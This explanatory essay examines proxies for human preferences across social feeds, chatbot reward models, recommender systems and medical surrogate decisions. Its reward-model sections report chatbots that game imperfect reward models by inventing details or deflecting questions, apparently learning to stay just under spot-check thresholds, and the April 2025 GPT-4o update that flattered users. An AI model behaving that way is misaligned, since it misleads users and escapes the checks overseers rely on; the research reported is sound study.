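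A quality rating enters the score in the same way but doesn't depend on what Anna wants. Editors might rate news sources for accuracy, or a classifier might detect insults. A platform could also reward posts that attract engagement from people who usually disagree with each other, since outrage is less likely to win approval from both sides.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) reviews what companies have learned about these signals and grew out of a workshop with people from industry and academia. It reports strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. Adding quality ratings and surveys about individual posts can increase retention further. One would expect this if people engage with some posts on impulse and regret it on reflection, because a feed that wastes less of their time gives them fewer reasons to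 leave.

It also helps explain why companies might miss the benefit. A two-week test will record the clicks that a ranking loses, but not the users it keeps from quitting months later. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. However, the evidence on retention comes mostly from the companies, which choose which results to publish.

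Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough to show up in a normal experiment. Companies can more easily measure changes in specific experiences, such as harassment.

User controls, such as a "not interested" button or a slider, let people correct the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use them, but that those who do tend to make choices that agree with surveys and quality ratings. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants tried sliders that adjusted a feed according to values. One user had felt unable to change what the algorithm showed because it relied on past behaviour. Another hoped to see the other side's views without always seeing them at their worst. People who are interested in sliders during a research session may not keep adjusting them at home, and a feed that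 works only for those who do would leave most users with the default.

### Stated preferences are proxies too

The survey results so far are evidence against engagement ranking only if people's answers reflect what they value better than their clicks do. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

One problem with surveys is that few people answer them, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and 600 of them are glad they did. If 1% of those 600 answer a survey about it, and 3% of the 400 who disliked it do, the company gets six positive answers and twelve negative ones. The post appears to have pleased a third of its audience when it pleased 60%. A larger survey would have the same bias. A company can partly correct for it, but only if it knows how the people who answer differ from the rest.

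People's answers may also describe the person they would like to be. Young adults who discussed their ideal news feeds for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) mentioned balance between political sides, accuracy, information and sensitivity, as well as entertainment. In the Twitter audit, though, ranking by people's answers about individual tweets showed them less from the other political side. The two studies asked different people, so they don't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But someone can sincerely want a balanced feed and dislike most of the posts that would balance it, and a company then has to decide which of those answers to follow.

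What people say they want can also be a poor guide to what they will use. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied customers of an online DVD rental service. They kept films they felt they should watch, such as serious documentaries, longer than films they simply wanted to watch. A streaming service that filled Anna's screen with the documentaries she asked for might leave her with nothing she felt like watching after work. But when she eventually watches one, she may later be glad she did. Her delay shows that her choices and her plans differ, but not which of them better reflects what she values.

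Even a poor proxy such as a survey can improve a score if its errors differ from those of the proxies already in use. Suppose clicks and survey answers each correlate .5 with true value. If they correlate .8 with each other, their sum correlates only .53 with true value, because they mostly repeat the same information and mistakes. If they correlate .2 with each other, the sum reaches .65. A survey that often disagrees with engagement can therefore be more useful than one that usually agrees, provided both have some connection to what people value. Angry replies may inflate a post's engagement score, and users' wish to seem well-informed may inflate its survey score, but few posts will benefit from both.

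### What courts have decided

In 2026 courts began to rule on feeds of this kind, mostly in cases about children. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had harmed a young woman through addictive design and had acted with both negligence and malice. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), she started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations for her anxiety and depression.

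The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Social Media Today's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube guilty of causing social media addiction* puts Meta's share at $4.2 million and YouTube's at $1.8 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

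The jury found these companies liable for the harm to one user, and the verdict may influence the cases of nearly 2,500 other plaintiffs in the same group. But the jury considered the ranking together with scrolling and other features, so it didn't decide how much of the harm came from the order of the posts. It also didn't have to decide whether adults endorse what their feeds show them.

A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the same week, but that case had even less to do with ranking. It concerned child sexual exploitation and whether Meta had misled the public about safety, according to Business Standard's *Restricting social harm*.

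In August, a California judge refused to block SB 976, a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He held that such feeds are a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than protected speech by the company, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). This free-speech ruling didn't require evidence that feeds reflect those interests accurately. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking accurately predicted what users would engage with, but they preferred the political tweets from a timeline without it.

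## Does a proxy stay accurate once people and systems respond to it?

Ranking posts for people may change their interests and the evidence of those interests, so comparing a feed to a mirror can be misleading. A system can get better at finding items whose scores are too high, people can change what they click or post to influence the ranking, and recommendations can change what people want.

### Reward models

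The clearest evidence on harder optimisation comes from chatbots. People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives in training, so developers use a proxy for human judgment.

1. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A reward model, which is a program that scores answers, learns from these choices. It usually assumes that people choose by the same noisy rule as in inverse reinforcement learning, so an answer with a two-point lead should win 88% of the time.
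3. Developers adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher. Alternatively, they have it write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a chatbot for a proxy's score before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a chatbot for a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality.

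True quality rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the chatbot's original behaviour and its optimised behaviour. The gain in true quality closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors erode that improvement. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$.

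The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which lets us calculate the best number of answers to compare. The table uses the example values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers compared | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

In this example, a developer who compares 1,000 answers instead of 150 loses only 5% of the possible gain. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and training on more comparisons reduced the damage, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

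Results for individual questions are much less regular than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the small reward model scored "a sponge" highest. The best of 100 was "a tornado", which the small model scored higher than the sponge and the large model scored much lower. Of 30,000 answers, the small model scored "a pothole" highest, and the large model also scored it higher than the sponge.

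Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the score, as it did when a service compared more films. Gao and colleagues' explanation fits the curves, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. It also left out errors in human judgment, because it defined true quality as the large reward model's score.

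Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula fits that method too, so overoptimization still occurs without a separate proxy.

### What later experiments found

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. It still ranks the answers correctly, so a longer search can't lower average quality. The effect of optimisation depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation selects.

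*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tests this by reversing a proxy's ranking in part of the range. When the reversal affected the best answers, results could look acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed as optimisation increased. Similarly, in the three-film example at the start, an error on a film that was neither the best nor the selected one did not affect the loss. A reward model's average accuracy therefore only weakly predicts how it will behave under optimisation, because most test answers are not among the best.

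True quality still falls during training in some recent systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes chatbots trained on scores from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and then tested on questions unlike those in training. On medical questions, true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak.

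In other experiments, true quality stops improving but does not fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small chatbots against small reward models and used two larger ones to measure true quality. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in true quality. The researchers think true quality levelled off rather than collapsing because training penalised the chatbots for departing from their original behaviour.

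Their most useful result is that two equally accurate reward models led chatbots to fail in opposite ways. Both models learned from the same comparisons, and each picked the better answer in 79.8% of test pairs, but one started from Alibaba's Qwen and the other from Meta's Llama.

| | Before training | After training with the Qwen-based model | After training with the Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
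| Invents details about something that doesn't exist | 83–95% | 97–100% | 17–30% |
| Leaves a factual question unanswered | 10–21% | 10% | 67–98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen-based one scored answers with confident details higher, so chatbots made such details up. The Llama-based one rewarded signs of diligence, so chatbots explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Both models had the same accuracy, so that measure did not reveal how differently they affected the chatbots.

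The chatbots also tended to agree with wrong answers that users suggested, but training didn't make this noticeably worse. Neither reward model gave extra points for agreement, so training didn't reinforce it. Wang and colleagues suspect the tendency would grow if a reward model did favour agreement. Their chatbots had only one to two billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

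### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the signals it used to train GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contain information. But users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

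OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but nobody had checked specifically for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because both relied on thumbs ratings, though the trial also measured usage and which of two answers people preferred. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up in training, they will probably do the same in a trial. The expert testers could notice the problem because their judgments didn't depend on how much users enjoyed an answer.

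OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

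OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.

This account is good evidence that a company may soon have to withdraw a model that passed a user trial. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time would not have caught the problem.

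### Creators and users who respond to the ranking

People also change what they produce to suit a ranking's weights. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to give more points to comments and emoji reactions. Hagey and Horwitz reported from an internal Facebook document that one Polish political party estimated the change had led it to shift from about half negative posts to 80% negative. This is one party's estimate, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. But if the estimate is right, some of the comments that Facebook took as a sign of meaningful interaction came from posts written to provoke them.

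Some users also change how they interact with content in order to influence recommendations. In a survey of 100 people who use recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*). On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

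Such campaigns can improve recommendations even though they make the data less truthful. In the researchers' model, a service with limited data keeps only the strongest patterns of taste, much as matrix factorisation does, and may discard a minority's tastes altogether.

Suppose eight readers rate a bestseller 5 and a niche book 0, while two readers do the opposite. The strength of each pattern (its singular value in the ratings matrix) is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is $5\sqrt8 \approx 14.1$ for the eight readers and $5\sqrt2 \approx 7.1$ for the two. If the service ignores any pattern weaker than 7.5, it discards the two readers' preference for the niche book and offers them the bestseller by default.

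Now suppose four of the bestseller readers rate the niche book 2.5 out of solidarity. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 7.6, so the service keeps it and starts recommending the niche book to the two people who want it. The four helpers still get the bestseller because they rated it higher. If they had given the niche book more than 5, they would have spoiled their own recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a boost of the right size helps the minority and leaves nobody worse off. The boost also raises the platform's engagement, even though the users may see it as a protest.

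They tested this on data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read, using a language model trained to recommend young-adult books. They altered the data so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also showed interest in ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the campaign was simulated, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. A group could also use this influence to suppress an author's books by coordinating bad reviews.

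### When recommendations change what people want

Even if everyone responds honestly, a recommender can make its own predictions come true by changing people's tastes. If Anna watches football clips every night for a year because her feed is full of them, she may come to like football. Measured by engagement, the recommender then appears to serve her well, even if she would never have chosen to become a football fan.

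A recommender optimised for engagement over months can score higher by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate these shifts before releasing a new recommender.

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose, so that it predicts their preferences at the next step.
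2. Simulate what the new recommender would show each person, what they would choose, and how their preferences would then move. Repeat this for as many steps as needed.
3. Compare the result with a "safe" baseline, either the person's initial preferences or the ones they would have developed with a feed of random items.
4. Penalise the recommender for moving people far from the baseline.

Let $x_t$ be the item a person chooses at time $t$, described by a list of numbers as in matrix factorisation. Let $u_t$ be their preferences under the new recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ their baseline preferences. The size of the shift is the expected value of

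$$D = \sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \right).$$

If a football clip is worth 8 to Anna now but would have been worth 3 to her without the feed, it adds 5 to the total.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose real preferences they could look up. The table shows how much these users valued the recommended items, measured by three standards.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
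|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises engagement over time, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but judged by what people initially wanted, the recommended items came to have slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

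The method also worked reasonably well when the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful ones. For example, it gave an unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17 over the three standards, when the true total was 3.36.

These results show that a recommender can have such an incentive and that a designer could detect it, but not that real feeds have large effects. The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain by changing people's preferences. The method also assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices, which critics of behavioural proxies doubt. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline is debatable too, because someone who discovers jazz through a good recommender has also moved away from them. Carroll and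 colleagues accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

### Evidence from real feeds

Field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes rather than tastes, and their results are mixed. According to Bocconi University, turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. But the participants had already used the algorithmic feed, and Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that such studies couldn't tell whether the feed had influenced them earlier.

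The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues supports this explanation. Switching people to the algorithmic feed changed their views on issues such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but switching them away from it had no comparable effect over the seven weeks. According to a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this is because people kept following accounts they had picked up from the algorithmic feed after it was switched off. The experiment found no effect in that time on which party people identified with.

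An algorithm can therefore have lasting effects through the data it leaves behind. A chronological feed normally shows posts from accounts a person chose to follow, but an earlier algorithm may have prompted some of those choices.

A platform's other activities can also affect the data its recommender learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign meant to serve a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. This can look like a lasting change in people's tastes even when part of it comes from what the recommender now shows them.

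Feedback can also affect an audience as a whole differently from its individual members. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders can broaden what each person explores while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. Suppose ten people each read a different obscure novel, and a recommender then leads them all to read the same bestseller. Each person has now read two books instead of one, but the bestseller accounts for half of all reading. A recommender trained on these records will have more evidence that people like the bestseller. Other studies find that recommendations narrow individual choices too, so the effect seems to depend on the system.

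None of these experiments tested whether real feeds steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The attitude changes they found are much smaller than those in the simulation, but experiments lasting a few weeks cannot rule out a slow drift over years.

### Keeping a proxy accurate

A developer can limit how hard a system optimises, and the right limit depends on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons:

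$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much true quality varies between answers, $K$ is the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and a developer has no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. At best, the comparisons identify the best of those $2M$ answers, and the maximum of many normally distributed values increases very slowly as their number grows.

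If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. Optimising beyond $K = \ln(1+2pM)$ cannot raise it further. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, although a plain logarithm did about as well. The experiments again used a large reward model as the measure of true quality, so Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with people.

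More comparisons also make a given amount of optimisation safer. When Wang and colleagues used the proxy to pick the best of 64 answers, the share of the gain in proxy score that was not matched by a gain in true quality fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

Collecting new comparisons as the system changes also helps, because people then judge the kinds of answer it now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that spreading reinforcement learning over $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to true quality. Four rounds would add $1.39\beta d$, and another four only $0.69\beta d$. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and also found that gains shrank. Each new reward model was harder to exploit, but most methods gained little after the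 third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives they tried.

Spot checks can also work, especially if they are frequent. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers during training, replaced the proxy's score with the true one, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy's score had been much too high. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer, so that the expected penalty stayed the same.

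| Share of answers checked | How often judges preferred the result to the original chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2%, with large fines | 67.2% |
| 20%, with small fines | 71.4% |

Part of the difference may be specific to this kind of training, because a few very large fines made learning erratic. Checking only suspicious answers was about as efficient per check as checking at random, but weak evidence suggested that chatbots learned to produce answers just below the threshold for suspicion, which isn't possible with random checks.

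The case for using signals that are expensive to fake rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A campaign can easily collect thousands of likes, but it would have to spend money to produce thousands of purchases. However, signals that cost money are rarer, and people sometimes buy on impulse, so a purchase may not reflect a considered preference.

Measuring people's preferences again won't by itself show whether the system has changed them. If the feed has turned Anna into a football fan, a new survey will find that she wants football, and the proxy will look more accurate than before. To detect the change, the company would need her answers from before the feed influenced her, or a comparison with similar people who saw something else.

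## What happens when errors are serious, permanent or fall on one group?

Most tests measure a proxy's average performance. The average is a fair summary if everyone bears a similar share of the errors, but it can hide a lot of harm if the same people bear them every time.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients who must choose among several treatments, and it tolerates an error of up to 1 point. It can use either of two proxies for what patients want. The first recommends whatever most patients prefer. This suits 900 patients, who lose 0.1 points each, but the other 100 weigh the side effects differently and lose 6 points each. The second proxy is a rough questionnaire, and with it every patient loses 0.8 points.

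| Proxy | Loss for each of the 900 | Loss for each of the 100 | Average loss | Patients over the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's preference | 0.1 | 6 | 0.69 | 100 |
| Questionnaire | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

A clinic that compared only the averages would choose the first proxy, even though its error is six times the tolerance for one patient in ten.

It also matters whether the same people are in the unlucky tenth each time. If a film service had the first proxy's losses and a different tenth of viewers were unlucky each evening, each viewer would lose about 35 points over 50 evenings. If the same tenth were unlucky every evening, they would lose 300 points each and the others would lose 5, though the average would still be about 35.

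### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. They apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The tool used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

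Cost is a plausible proxy for need because sicker people usually get more care. The tool predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients at the same scores.

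Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient whose care cost as much as a White patient's was probably sicker. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' need. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

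To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

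| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably well on every outcome, much as different sets of weights do near a flat maximum. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last, so models with similar overall performance can treat one group very differently.

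Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

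### From need to preference

The hospital used cost as a proxy for patients' needs rather than their preferences. But cost partly reflects how people behave, and it depends on what care they could get as well as what they needed. Engagement has a similar weakness, since people can click only on what a service shows them, and some click more readily than others.

The hospital's tool compared patients with one another, so when it underrated a whole group, members of that group lost places. A feed instead compares posts for a single reader, so an error does harm only if it differs between kinds of post. For example, older readers might tap "like" on family photos but not on long articles that they enjoy just as much. A model could predict their likes perfectly and still show them too few articles.

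Testing the model against more likes would not reveal the problem. Similarly, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the hospital's cost measure would have passed a conventional validity check. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they also had diagnoses and blood test results. There is no comparable objective measure of what someone values, so this kind of bias is harder to detect in a preference proxy.

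### What an unconscious patient would have wanted

A patient in a coma can't tell her doctors whether she wants dialysis. If she left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should make the choice the patient would have made. The surrogate's guess about that choice serves as a proxy for the patient's preferences.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested surrogates' guesses about what patients would want. Researchers asked patients for their preferences in hypothetical situations, then asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law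 would appoint.

According to the review, talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either, though results differ between individual studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. It also reports that accuracy varies from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. Otherwise it predicts refusal. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

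This result is striking for such a crude proxy, but the rule's errors fall on people who disagree with the majority. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive, and Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify these people.

Surrogates can have the same weakness. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their surrogates were right in 192 cases (96%) but identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Always predicting "yes" would have been right in 97.5% of cases but identified none of the five. Agreement between patients and surrogates, measured by kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance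 and 1 is perfect agreement.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined predictor, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They would survey many people about their treatment wishes, then use characteristics such as age, education, ethnicity and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want.

This could help groups whose wishes differ from the majority's, though overall accuracy might hardly rise. Suppose 80% of a group of 900 people would refuse a treatment, but only 40% of a group of 100 would. Predicting that everyone would refuse is right for 720 + 40 = 760 people, or 76%. Predicting that the larger group would refuse and the smaller group would accept is right for 720 + 60 = 780, or 78%. Accuracy rises by only two points overall, but from 40% to 60% in the smaller group. However, the new rule is wrong about the 40 people in that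 group who would refuse, for whom the old rule was right.

### Predicting from a person's own records

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed using evidence about the individual instead. They would further train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to estimate what the patient would probably have chosen. Ideally, patients would agree to this before they lost the ability to decide.

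Two years later, the same group replied to its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They say they have not yet completed or formally tested a prototype, so the evidence comes from simpler systems.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the respondents' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how evenly people's wishes divide. If 65% wanted resuscitation, for instance, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

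Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir also tested a language model, GPT-4, on choices between treatments in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*. They created 50 synthetic patients from real choices about cancer care. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. They gave GPT-4 some of a patient's answers and asked it to predict the others.

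Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 50% for guessing at random between two treatments. In an experiment that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 also did better when the treatments differed more obviously, which is probably when patients find the choice easiest.

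These results may not hold for patients with unusual wishes. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the earlier accuracy of about 70% came from data in which people's preferences were similar, and that it was still unclear whether language models could predict how individuals differ. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

### The case for using predictors when relatives also err

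The best argument for these tools is that relatives' guesses are also unreliable. If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, it makes little sense to reject a predictor because it is sometimes wrong. Some patients also have no relative to ask. Earp and colleagues add that a model could search more of a patient's records than anyone could remember, and that relatives might find the decision less distressing if they didn't have to rely only on their own guess.

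A predictor can be useful without being more accurate than relatives. Suppose a relative and a model are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and patients are equally likely to want or refuse the treatment. Both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right in $.49/(.49+.09) \approx 84\%$ of cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, but the family at least knows to look for more evidence. As with clicks and survey answers, the benefit shrinks if both make the same mistakes, as they would if both assumed that the patient was typical.

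Relatives seem open to using preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. Even so, many interviewees thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how such decisions are made. They also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the tools might be biased against minorities.

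### The objection from autonomy

Some critics think that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect the patient. Starke and Jox, who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding and applying their personal reasons, which comes from knowing them. On this view, a guess based on someone's age and religion doesn't respect their autonomy, even if it is correct.

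Earp and colleagues reply that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma, it is useful to know this even if nobody knows why. A personalised model might also point to evidence. In their example, it finds a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. His family could then judge how much weight to give the email. This reply is persuasive when the model finds a real email, but weaker when it only produces a plausible explanation, which may not be what determined its prediction.

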